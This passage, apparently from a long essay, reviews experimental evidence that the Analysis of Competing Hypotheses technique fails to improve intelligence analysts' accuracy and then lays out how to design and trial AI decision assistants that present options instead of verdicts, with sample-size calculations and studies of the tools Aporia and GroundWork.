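*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reported an experiment by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Paul Lehner and the same colleagues published it in a journal in 2008. Participants received evidence in stages, and the later evidence supported a hypothesis that the early evidence had counted against. The researchers measured how much people's confidence in their first hypothesis influenced how they interpreted the later evidence. ACH reduced this bias in people with no experience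 of intelligence work but made no difference to experienced analysts, partly because the analysts showed less of the bias to begin with. The experiment had only 24 participants across four conditions, and some of those meant to work without ACH already knew it.

### Fifty British analysts

The most informative test involved 50 analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience in the job, who were attending a training course at a British intelligence organisation. The researchers randomly chose half of them to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it on a problem. The other half worked on the same problem however they liked, and learned ACH afterwards.

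In the problem, a government has captured a man from a region with four tribes, which make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned 12 facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each was in every tribe. They had to give the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The answers, calculated by Bayes' rule with the facts treated as independent, were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so he most likely came from the third tribe, the Conda.

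Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared the analysts' probabilities with these. The average gap was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't suggest that ACH helped. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it, as support theory predicts when people judge each hypothesis separately.

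In a second paper on the same experiment, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) went through what the analysts had written down.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
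| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The results in the top three rows favor decomposition. ACH made analysts more thorough and better at judging evidence. Their ratings of how useful each fact was correlated at 0.68 with a statistical measure of its usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other group.

Using ACH didn't lead to better answers. In the group without ACH, people who were better at telling which facts mattered also gave more accurate probabilities, but this relationship was almost absent in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working along the rows makes analysts consider one piece of evidence at a time, and that ACH gives them only a crude rule for combining the evidence. ACH users may also have lost accuracy by neglecting the tribes' shares of the population, which the method has no step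 for using.

The crude rule can't be the whole explanation, because most of the participants trained in ACH didn't follow it. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, as their training required, and 19 counted evidence on both sides. So the experiment tested what happens when an agency teaches ACH and tells people to use it, more than how ACH would perform if everyone applied it exactly. For an agency deciding what to teach, the effect of teaching the method matters more. Dhami and colleagues also mention army intelligence officers who avoided ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

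The untrained analysts showed little of the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Of the 20 whose method was clear, only four counted supporting evidence alone. Sixteen of the 25 drew a matrix unprompted, 14 with the hypotheses in columns, as in ACH. The two groups therefore differed less than the design suggests, and the comparison may understate the effect of a matrix on someone who would not think to draw one.

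### Rescaling and averaging

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami got much larger improvements by correcting the analysts' numbers afterwards. One correction makes a set of probabilities add up to 100% while changing them as little as possible. If an analyst gives four hypotheses 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the correction takes five points off each. This cut the average error of the 50 analysts from 23 percentage points to 15. It also removed nearly all the difference between the two groups.

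They then averaged the corrected probabilities of several analysts. Most of the gain came from the first three people, and averaging all 50 reduced the error to 9 points. Neither correction requires analysts to do anything differently, but an agency has to ask several people for a probability on the same question.

Those gains look less impressive beside some very simple answers to the same problem.

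| Source of the probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 points |
| Analysts with ACH | 26 points |
| Analysts without ACH | 21 points |
| All 50 analysts, corrected to total 100% | 15 points |
| 25% for every tribe | 14 points |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 10 points |
| Average of all 50 corrected analysts | 9 points |

Someone who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25% would have been more accurate than the typical analyst, even after the correction. Copying the tribes' shares of the population would have come close to the average of all 50, though it would have meant naming the wrong tribe. Much of the error came from totals that were far too high, so the improvement from fixing them doesn't show that the analysts had learned much from the evidence.

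Averaging did bring out some of the analysts' knowledge. As the researchers averaged more analysts, the group's ranking of the four tribes got steadily closer to the correct order. Averaging random numbers also reduced the size of the error, but it never improved the ranking.

Real forecasts provide better evidence for such corrections. Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious, and that moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the problem. Bradley Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 on a classified prediction market, where US analysts bet on future events and could see the group's combined estimate. Its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had reached in the usual way. Training can also help. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, only 53% of analysts consistently chose the hypothesis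 they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayes' rule, 83% did.

### Tests with vaguer evidence

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on evidence in the form that agencies use, because real analysts seldom have exact figures such as how many members of a tribe speak a language. In six cases, 227 Canadians with university degrees judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case included statements from two informants and a background check that called one of the two possibilities "likely" or "highly likely". The informants were rated on a NATO scale, on which A1 means a completely reliable source with completely credible information, and F3 means a source of unknown reliability whose information is possibly true.

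There was no true answer to compare with, so Karvetski and Mandel first asked the participants what probability each of these labels meant to them. They could then work out what each person ought to conclude from their own numbers. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, F3 to mean 55% and A1 to mean 95%. According to the background check, the suspect is likely to be a street artist, so the odds that he is one start at 3 to 1. The F3 informant agrees, which raises the odds to about 3.7 to 1. The A1 informant says that he is a gang member, which multiplies the odds by 5/95, bringing them down to 0.19 to 1. This person should therefore put the chance that the suspect is a gang member at 84%.

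People did not move nearly that far. In this case their own numbers implied a 71% chance on average, but the probability they gave averaged 58% after the researchers adjusted each person's two probabilities to add up to 100%. People came about equally close to the probabilities their own numbers implied whether or not they used ACH.

ACH may have made people slightly less consistent. The six cases formed three pairs, and the second case in each pair was the first with the two hypotheses swapped. People's answers within a pair should have matched, but they differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a gap of borderline statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. When they said an informant was as likely to be wrong as right, his statement still had about a third of the effect of a statement from a perfectly reliable informant.

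These were members of the public who had read a one-page introduction to ACH, so they may have used it badly. In another experiment by the two researchers and Daniel Irwin, 147 Canadians played analysts and gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less coherent afterwards. They also tended to count the same information twice when two facts always went together, and did so more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see.

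Other researchers have found no benefit either. Martha Whitesmith, who wrote *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, tested seven British intelligence professionals and 39 staff and students at King's College London. ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. In the book, she advises finding the conditions in which analysts are least prone to bias and relying on those more than on ACH.

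Enide Maegherman and colleagues (2021) gave 191 law students a case in which the suspect looked guilty and let them choose what further evidence to collect. One group had learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and the other had read a short warning about cognitive biases. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, and they ended up equally sure of his guilt, so ACH did no better than the warning. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH used its matrix.

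### Changing the layout

Most of these experiments tested the whole procedure, but a later one tested only the layout. It comes closer to framing mode because people received a matrix with every rating already filled in. The 161 participants, students and staff at a British university, had to decide which of two hypotheses was more likely, given 12 pieces of evidence. Some saw the usual ACH matrix, with a column for each hypothesis, some saw it turned on its side, with a row for each hypothesis, and some read the evidence as two paragraphs of text.

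One of the two hypotheses had more evidence for it, but the other was stronger once the evidence against each was counted too. Most people who saw the hypotheses in rows chose the stronger one. With the usual matrix, which puts hypotheses in columns, or with the text, a majority chose the other, as if they had looked only at supporting evidence. The researchers think rows helped because people could read everything about one hypothesis before going on to the next. Rotating a table can thus change the conclusions people draw from the same content. The test would be worth repeating with more hypotheses, since two are easy to compare in any format.

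Trained people seem less dependent on the layout. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets got similar problems in the usual ACH format, two-thirds weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis. Nearly all of these (98%) also changed their minds when the researchers changed how credible the evidence was. A third of the few who used only the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH recommends, changed their minds.

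A less rigid technique has had one good result. Jennifer Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2021) built TRACE, a web application that supports analysts' reasoning without making them follow steps in a fixed order. In their test, American graduates recruited online reasoned better with TRACE than with a fixed-order technique or no technique. However, the researchers were testing their own tool, and they scored how well people argued, not whether they were right.

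### The verdict on ACH, and its defenders

Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, looked for every experiment that had properly tested ACH and found six, described in seven articles. The six are the MITRE experiment, the experiment with 50 British analysts, the two Canadian experiments, and those by Whitesmith and by Maegherman. Wilcox and Mandel conclude that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might be useful. They advise agencies not to require ACH.

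That seems right as a summary of the six experiments, but they are a weak basis for a general conclusion. Only three of the samples included intelligence analysts, 69 in total. Mandel ran three of the six experiments. Folker's experiment, the one that found a clear gain in accuracy, isn't on the list.

Coulthart reached nearly the opposite conclusion a few years earlier. In the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart searched a random sample of more than 2,000 studies for evidence on 12 techniques, and found moderate to strong support for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. A 2017 article called the evidence on ACH highly credible. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reject this, since the experiments available by then were small and their results equivocal. The dissertation also found that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against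 a hypothesis, which counts against ACH's scoring rule.

Devil's advocacy also has a mixed record. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it did not make people genuinely reconsider, and sometimes left them more confident in the view they already held.

Heuer wanted to judge the techniques by the quality of the analysis rather than its accuracy, because a forecast that gives an event a 30% chance isn't wrong if the event happens, and circumstances change after an analyst has written. Heuer and a co-author, Randolph Pherson, also argued that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to address a known weakness in human thinking and seems to work. But hundreds of forecasts can be scored together even if a single one is hard to score, and the problem of the captured man had an answer that anyone could calculate. Agencies treated face validity as a reason to adopt a technique,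 when it is only a reason to test one.

Artner and colleagues tried to judge quality by reading 63 papers from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole US intelligence community. Eighteen visibly used a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. Those papers considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which mostly assumed that current trends would continue. This modestly supports decomposition, since the benefit was that readers saw more possibilities. However, the reviewers knew which papers had used a technique, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that already called for several scenarios. Artner and colleagues do not describe any of the 18 papers as using ACH.

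Another defence of ACH is that it leaves an audit trail, so a colleague can see what an analyst considered and where they disagree. The British experiment partly supports this. Dhami and colleagues could compare the conclusion with the working for all 25 analysts who used ACH, but for only 16 of the 25 who didn't. However, nine of the ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, while all 16 non-users whose working could be checked were consistent. A manager who relied on one of those nine matrices to explain the analyst's conclusion would have been misled, though comparing the two would have revealed the mismatch.

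ACH might also work better in a group, where colleagues can use the matrix to see exactly which ratings they disagree about, but there is little evidence on this. In a 2008 study by Gregorio Convertino and colleagues, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH, and all the groups showed confirmation bias. The bias was weaker in groups whose members had started out with different beliefs, which suggests that the mix of people matters. Because every group used ACH, the study could not test whether ACH itself reduced the bias.

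Defenders of the technique also say the experiments are too artificial. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. Others have doubted this, and I am inclined to as well.

A matrix saves little effort when four hypotheses and 12 facts fit on one page, but it might save much more with hundreds of reports. The researchers also supplied the four hypotheses, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of hypotheses they would otherwise have missed. Generating hypotheses is the part of the method closest to what an assistant in framing mode would do.

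A reader who annotated the review on the web annotation site Hypothesis (2024) suggests that ACH may look useless because Heuer's ideas have already spread through the profession. This explanation fits the British analysts who drew matrices unprompted and the MITRE results, in which only people from outside intelligence work benefited. It doesn't fit the Canadian experiments, where the participants were members of the public and ACH still didn't help them.

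In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, a third said they never used structured techniques. Almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow. Yet in Coulthart's survey, analysts under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them. Training and belief in the techniques' value made more difference.

### When AI does the analysis

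An AI could fill in a large matrix in seconds and apply the same scoring rule to every row, which only one of the 25 British analysts using ACH did. But its ratings might not be good. In Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, a menu of structured techniques improved some models' hypotheses and made others' worse.

AI analysts can also be inconsistent. Researchers had AI analysts built on four language models test hypotheses on three datasets, one of them from a well-known study of soccer referees in which many human teams had analysed the same data. Separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Changing the persona in the instructions from the most sceptical to the one keenest to confirm the hypothesis changed the share of analyses that supported it by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. All of these analyses had passed an audit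 for validity.

Averaging several runs of the AI, as Mandel and colleagues averaged analysts' judgments, would reduce random disagreements between runs but not a slant they all share because they began with the same instructions.

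## How to design and test an assistant that gives no answer

Intelligence agencies taught ACH for years before anyone properly measured whether it led analysts to better answers. Developers could easily release an assistant in framing mode without that kind of test, because a careful layout of options looks useful whether or not it helps. The history of the structured techniques suggests how to build such an assistant and what a trial should include.

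### What went wrong with the structured techniques

ACH spread because it looked sound. In a 2009 handbook, the US government wrote that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) that the handbook cites no evidence for this. Mandel and Dhami often met trainers who thought they had nothing to lose by teaching such methods. In the experiment with British analysts, a randomly chosen ACH user had a 62% chance of being less accurate than a randomly chosen analyst from the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to assume that a structured layout is harmless.

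Artner and colleagues found in 2014 that none of the agencies they asked about routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques. A developer can avoid this problem by logging which layout each user saw and what the user then chose.

Some early studies of ACH had no control group, or an unsuitable one. A good control group can reveal quite small benefits. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that a training module of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over a control group in four years of forecasting tournaments. Practice also improved accuracy, so without a control group nobody could have separated its effect from the training's.

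Most researchers who tested ACH measured confirmation bias or something similar, but not accuracy. They could therefore have missed what happened with the British analysts, who got better at judging which facts were useful but didn't give better answers. Someone testing an assistant would make the same kind of mistake if they only counted how many considerations users mention or asked whether users felt well informed.

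ACH also discards supporting evidence and doesn't define what makes evidence "consistent". A British handbook suggests a better question: "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would the evidence be?" An assistant could answer that for every hypothesis. For example, if a symptom occurs in 60 of 100 patients with one disease and 20 of 100 with another, the layout should show both numbers.

ACH has no step for base rates either. An assistant's table could start with a row showing how common each possibility is among similar people, before any test results are considered. For a diagnosis, though, a reader can multiply base rates by likelihoods, so showing both comes close to giving an unstated verdict. A developer who left them out to avoid this would withhold what the reader most needs.

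### Testing the lists before recruiting people

A developer can find many faults without recruiting participants. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models short lists of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They scored the models from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines coverage and validity. The largest model scored 0.77 when it judged words one at a time, but 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fit.

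So it may be safer to give an assistant a long checklist from a clinical guideline and ask it to judge each entry than to ask it to write a list from memory. Letting the model reason before answering also helps, and it almost closed GPT-5.1's gap on the word task. But that task had a simple rule, and no simple rule defines everything a man with prostate cancer should consider. When Chen and colleagues had models write computer tests, which also lack such a rule, reasoning helped less reliably. Generating extra candidates and checking them did not fix the problem.

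AI reviewers are also poor at finding what a list leaves out. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists and found that models detected false entries six to seven times as often as omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar weakness in AI judges of clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it covers made the judges good enough to use. People should therefore write the answer key for omissions, and do so before they see the assistant's lists.

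The assistant's list should also stay the same when the user's opinion changes. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that, among 14 leading models tested, those most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular conclusion. Choosing the most capable model may therefore make the list more likely to change. A developer could run each case three times, with a user who leans towards surgery, one who leans towards monitoring and one who has no view, and count how many entries change.

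### Four groups and three planted errors

A trial of framing mode needs at least four groups, all working on the same cases, with one AI system supplying all the help.

| Group | What participants get |
|---|---|
| No aid | The case notes, and a chance to reconsider their first answer |
| Frame only | Options, evidence, tensions and cruxes, with no verdict |
| Recommendation only | The AI's answer, with its reasons |
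| Own judgement, then recommendation | The AI's answer, after they have recorded their own |

Comparing the frame group with the recommendation group tests whether people decide at least as well without a recommendation. The last group is included because people who think for themselves first may get much of the benefit of framing mode and still see the AI's answer. The unaided group takes a second look at each case because reconsidering might improve answers even without AI. If funding allows, researchers should add a fifth group that gets both the frame and the recommendation, to isolate the effect of removing the recommendation.

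In the trial closest to this design, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 doctors and other medical staff decided under time pressure whether injured children in simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each participant worked through 12 cases, some without AI, some with an AI summary of the patient's information, and some with the summary plus recommendations, a few of which were wrong.

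Only the summary with recommendations led to significantly more correct decisions than no AI. But the two AI displays did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that the recommendations caused the improvement. The recommendations also appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already reached a decision, so that condition resembled the last group in the table. Mastrianni and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people who had to decide before seeing the AI's advice accepted less of it, whether it was right or wrong.

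To find out whether people correct faulty frames, researchers have to plant the faults. The 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen could supply all three kinds:

- *A missing option:* the list leaves out ectopic pregnancy.
- *A false consideration:* the layout reports a negative pregnancy test, but the case notes show that nobody did one.
- *A misleading crux:* the layout presents a kidney scan as the test that would settle the matter, when the doctor should first find out whether she is pregnant.

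The recommendation groups would get advice to treat her for appendicitis. A doctor who misses any of these faults could make the same dangerous mistake, so the comparison between frames and recommendations is fair.

Each participant might see nine sound cases and three faulty ones, since people who see an error in every case will soon stop trusting the assistant. Every case should appear in its sound version for some participants and in a faulty version for others. Otherwise, a difference between sound and faulty cases might only mean that some patients were harder to diagnose. Researchers should report results for sound and faulty cases separately so that a clinic can weight them by how often its own system is wrong.

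According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients. This is the only planted-error study here that compares omissions with other errors in human review. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which is better than the fault-tree experiment would suggest, but they caught only a quarter to a third of each. Doctors probably also have a clearer idea of what a message should contain than patients have of what belongs on a list of treatments.

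The cases also need a pilot test, because help can't improve accuracy much on a case that nearly everyone gets right without it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, an earlier study by some of the sepsis researchers, the researchers picked cases for their complexity, but many clinicians found them straightforward.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | How often a list of fixed length contains the right answer |
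| Weighted omissions | How much harm the missing entries could do |
| Correct selection | How often people pick the right answer when the list contains it |
| Correction of planted errors | How often people notice a fault and avoid acting on it |
| Brier score | How close people's probabilities are to the truth |
| Evidence threshold | How much evidence people need before saying yes |
| Coherence | How far people's probabilities are from a set that adds up to 100% |
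| Time | How long each decision takes, including reading |

Weighting omissions requires a scale of harm. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) grades each omission from "none" to "high". Suppose a low-harm omission counts as 1 and a high-harm one as 10. A list that leaves out four minor pieces of follow-up advice then scores 4, and a list that leaves out only ectopic pregnancy scores 10. The weights are a matter of judgement, so researchers should fix them before seeing any results.

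Omissions and false statements also need separate scores. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) evaluates eight models. When deciding how to investigate a possible cancer, the models omitted necessary decisions at a rate of 33.4% and made wrong ones at a rate of 0.3%. When deciding how far a cancer had spread, they had an omission rate of 3.1% and an error rate of 48.2%. A combined score would hide that the two tasks need different fixes.

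Coherence is useful mainly for finding out why people's probabilities are wrong. Someone who gives each of four mutually exclusive hypotheses a 50% chance is incoherent, since the total is 200%. Changing each to 25% would make the probabilities coherent, even if the person knew nothing about the case.

Researchers should name one main outcome in advance. If they test eight independent measures at the usual 5% level, there is a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) that at least one will show a significant difference even if the assistant has no effect. The best main outcome is probably the share of good decisions, weighted by how often the AI is wrong in real use.

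### Scoring a choice that has no right answer

When a choice, such as a medical treatment, has no known right answer, researchers can ask experts to rate every option in advance. The five experts in the sepsis trial had 15 to 22 years of intensive care experience. They gave the top score to between one and four treatments per patient, and for every patient they rated at least three as somewhat likely to help. Many doctors whose choices counted as suboptimal may therefore have picked a reasonable treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are an imperfect stand-in for whether patients survive.

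An expert panel is even less suitable for the 62-year-old man with prostate cancer, because experts can't rate how much he values his sex life, though they can identify treatments that would be a mistake for him.

Another approach is to ask what the person cares about and check whether the choice fits. In the ProtecT trial, compared with monitoring, surgery prevented the cancer from spreading in about 4.7 more men per 100 and left about 11 more per 100 wearing pads. If a man cared only about those two outcomes, surgery would suit him if he considered spread more than 2.3 times as bad as wearing pads (11 ÷ 4.7). A man who says "ten times as bad" and chooses monitoring seems to have misunderstood something, but "about twice as bad" is too close to 2.3 to judge whether a man's choice fits.

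This method assumes that people know their priorities and can put numbers on them, but many can't. The assistant's layout could also change those priorities, and people would then choose consistently with the new ones. Researchers should therefore ask people about their goals before showing them any layout, and perhaps again afterwards to see whether the goals have changed.

Later regret is easy to ask about but hard to interpret, because it depends so much on luck. Two men can choose monitoring for the same good reasons, and only the one whose cancer spreads is likely to regret it. Random assignment evens out luck between large groups, but a small trial will still get noisy results. Men may also defend a choice they can't undo, or believe in hindsight that they should have seen the outcome coming.

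A chapter from the US National Academies describes reducing hindsight bias by requiring people to give reasons against the explanation they favour. Before asking each man whether he regrets his treatment, a researcher could ask him how the other treatments might have turned out worse.

None of the three methods is good enough alone. The most defensible combination seems to be a panel to identify clearly bad choices and a check against goals stated beforehand.

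### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose people make good decisions 47% of the time with one kind of help and 56% with another, roughly the gap between no AI and a recommendation in the sepsis trial. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the trial's *power*, its chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. The result is 7.84 × 0.4955 ÷ 0.0081, or about 480 decisions per group.

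The calculation of the sample size, n, assumes that each decision comes from a different person. Decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar in quality, so each additional one adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of decisions per person and r is the correlation between them. Sivaraman and colleagues considered correlations from 0.1 to 0.4 when they planned the sepsis trial.

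| Decisions per person | Correlation | Decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 480 | 480 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 672 | 135 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1,248 | 250 |

A four-group trial in which each person makes five decisions needs between 540 and 1,000 people. The sepsis trial had 228 doctors, who made 225 decisions without AI, so it isn't surprising that the recommendation's advantage over no AI fell just short of significance.

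If researchers make three comparisons between groups instead of one, and tighten the significance level to account for the extra chances of a false positive, the basic figure rises from 480 to about 640. They need about 150 faulty cases per group to distinguish a 25% correction rate for planted errors from a 40% rate. If a quarter of all cases are faulty, that means 600 decisions per group, before any allowance for correlation.

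Showing that people decide *at least as well* with a frame takes far more data. Suppose both kinds of help lead to good decisions half the time, and researchers want to rule out a shortfall of more than five percentage points. They would need 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,570 independent decisions per group. None of the trials of evidence displays with doctors or pilots came close to that number. Adding participants also doesn't make up for having too few cases, because six patients may be unusual however many doctors assess them.

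### Aporia: questions for programmers

Programmers who ask an AI agent to add a feature usually leave many details open, and the agent fills them in without asking. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that turns those details into yes-or-no questions. For a website that manages papers submitted to a conference, one question is whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. The programmer can read an argument for each answer and look at the relevant code. Aporia keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit, writes tests for each one, and builds the feature when told to.

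Fourteen programmers each added one feature to a website with the assistant Aporia and another with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both ran on the same AI model. With Aporia, the programmers made three times as many decisions overall, and 13.5 times as many in response to the assistant's questions. The second figure mostly reflects how rarely Claude Code asks questions, but nine of the 14 programmers said Aporia had raised things they hadn't thought of.

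Afterwards, without looking at the code, participants described the rules their feature followed. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. Aporia's users therefore had a more accurate idea of what the AI had built, which is important for oversight. But nobody scored whether the rules were good, so the study doesn't show that Aporia led to better decisions.

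Participants also rated their confidence before and after answering detailed questions about their design. The two ratings correlated strongly when participants used Aporia (0.70) but only weakly when they used Claude Code (0.26). Kasibatla and colleagues take this to mean that Aporia users had already thought their designs through. With 14 people, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance, and confidence can stay stable even when it is misplaced.

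The study shows some ways questions can fail. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Another would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper but accepted it because the existing code had one. Kasibatla and colleagues had settled on yes-or-no questions, five at a time, because people testing early versions found open questions too demanding and long lists overwhelming. To check for automatic agreement, a developer could reverse the wording of half the questions and see whether people still click yes.

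Programmers can add decisions that Aporia doesn't ask about, but only if they think of them. Kasibatla and colleagues recognise the risk that the assistant will fail to ask about something important. They could measure this risk by removing one important question and counting how many programmers raise the issue themselves.

### GroundWork: maps of an argument

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of that name for people who have to reach a conclusion from many documents. The tool breaks the documents into claims, evidence, objections and the assumptions that connect evidence to claims. Users arrange these on a screen and can trace each one to its source. The AI can suggest additions, but they enter the argument only if the user accepts them. The tool can also compare claims in a matrix based on ACH. Unlike ACH's scoring rule, the matrix counts supporting evidence.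 It lists the evidence that best distinguishes between the claims first.

In one of the researchers' demonstrations, an analyst compares the claim that the United States can end its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years with the claim that it cannot. Most of the evidence fits both claims. The useful result is a set of questions on which the answer depends, chiefly whether new processing plants and magnet factories can expand fast enough.

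Another demonstration shows how counting pieces of evidence can mislead. Sixteen pieces of evidence supported the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and four opposed it. But 12 of the 16 came from studies in mice, and the drug had failed in a trial with patients. The case for the drug depended on an assumption that none of the documents stated, that results in mice would carry over to people. GroundWork helped the fictional researcher see this, but a hurried reader might have looked only at the count.

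The user study consisted of guided demonstrations for a consultant, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. It did not compare GroundWork with another interface or measure accuracy, so the case for GroundWork still rests on face validity, as the case for ACH did when agencies adopted it. Vink and colleagues warn that a coherent argument map does not prove that the reasoning is sound.

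The professionals' comments are still useful for design. The lawyer said that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower ones, and the immunologist gave little weight to papers that had not passed peer review. A layout should therefore show each source's standing beside its evidence. The consultant said that working through documents also helped in learning to understand them. An assistant that supplies a finished frame might remove that chance to learn. Researchers could test this by giving participants a final case without help.

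*Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) proposes a system that makes cruxes more central. The system reports the competing explanations, how plausible each one is, and what evidence would decide between them. It commits to an explanation only when that explanation's score passes a threshold, which is higher for riskier decisions. Pareschi illustrates the idea with epidemics and cyberattacks. The method assumes that its catalogue of possible causes contains the true ones, so it doesn't solve the problem of the missing option.

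### Averaging several people's judgements

For questions of fact, asking three people and averaging their answers may work better than structuring one person's thinking, since averaging helped the British analysts more than ACH did.

The benefit of averaging estimates depends on people making different mistakes. If three doctors' errors are equally large and unrelated, averaging their estimates cuts the expected squared error to a third of one doctor's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 73%, because (1 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.73. Showing all three doctors the same AI layout would probably make their errors more alike, especially if the layout left something out, so they should record their estimates before they see it.

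The four-group trial could test this at almost no extra cost. Researchers would average the probabilities given by unaided participants in random groups of three and compare the averages with the probabilities given by single participants who had the frame. If the averages were clearly more accurate, a clinic might do better to spend its money on second and third opinions.

An assistant can include averaged estimates when it lays out a choice. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that intelligence agencies should bring forecasting methods and structured techniques closer together. In the prostate case, three doctors could separately estimate the chance that the man's tumour is more aggressive than his biopsy suggests. The assistant would show him their average and leave him to decide how much risk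 he can live with, since averaging other people's preferences can't settle what he should want.

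## When an assistant should give the answer after all

The 62-year-old man with early prostate cancer will have to live with whatever his treatment does to him. This is the simplest reason to think the person affected should do the final weighing of the options, and it involves both values and responsibility.

First, the facts leave his choice open. Whether a lower risk of spread is worth a higher risk of wearing pads depends on how bad he would find each outcome, and he can't learn that from a trial of other men. An assistant that recommends surveillance has either guessed his values or used someone else's. A doctor who guesses wrong affects her own patients, but a popular assistant with one fixed view of leakage would apply it to everyone who asked. OpenAI gives a similar reason for training its models to follow instructions instead of their own view of what is good for society. Otherwise,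 the company writes, it "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Responsibility matters even where there is a right answer. A doctor who diagnoses a skin lesion is accountable for the diagnosis to her patient and perhaps to a court. If she relays an assistant's verdict that she can't assess, nobody who understands the decision is accountable for it.

Both parts support the view that the person should decide, but neither shows that the assistant should keep its opinion to itself. A surgeon can say "I would have the operation" and leave the patient free to refuse. The assistant should withhold its opinion only if hearing it makes people worse at weighing the options themselves, and the evidence on that is mixed. Recommendations made Benk and Miller's puzzle solvers more inclined to say yes, for better or worse. In the sepsis trial, doctors who saw a recommended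 treatment decided at least as well as those who saw a list.

The argument from values also weakens once someone has stated his values. Suppose the man says that spread would be ten times as bad as wearing pads, and that he cares about nothing else. Surgery suits him better at any ratio above about 2.3, so an assistant that still declines to say "surgery" is only leaving him to do the arithmetic. It could even have given a conditional answer before he stated his values: "If spread seems more than about twice as bad to you as wearing pads, surgery fits better. If not, monitoring does." This answer leaves the value judgement to him and is much more useful than two columns of pros and cons.

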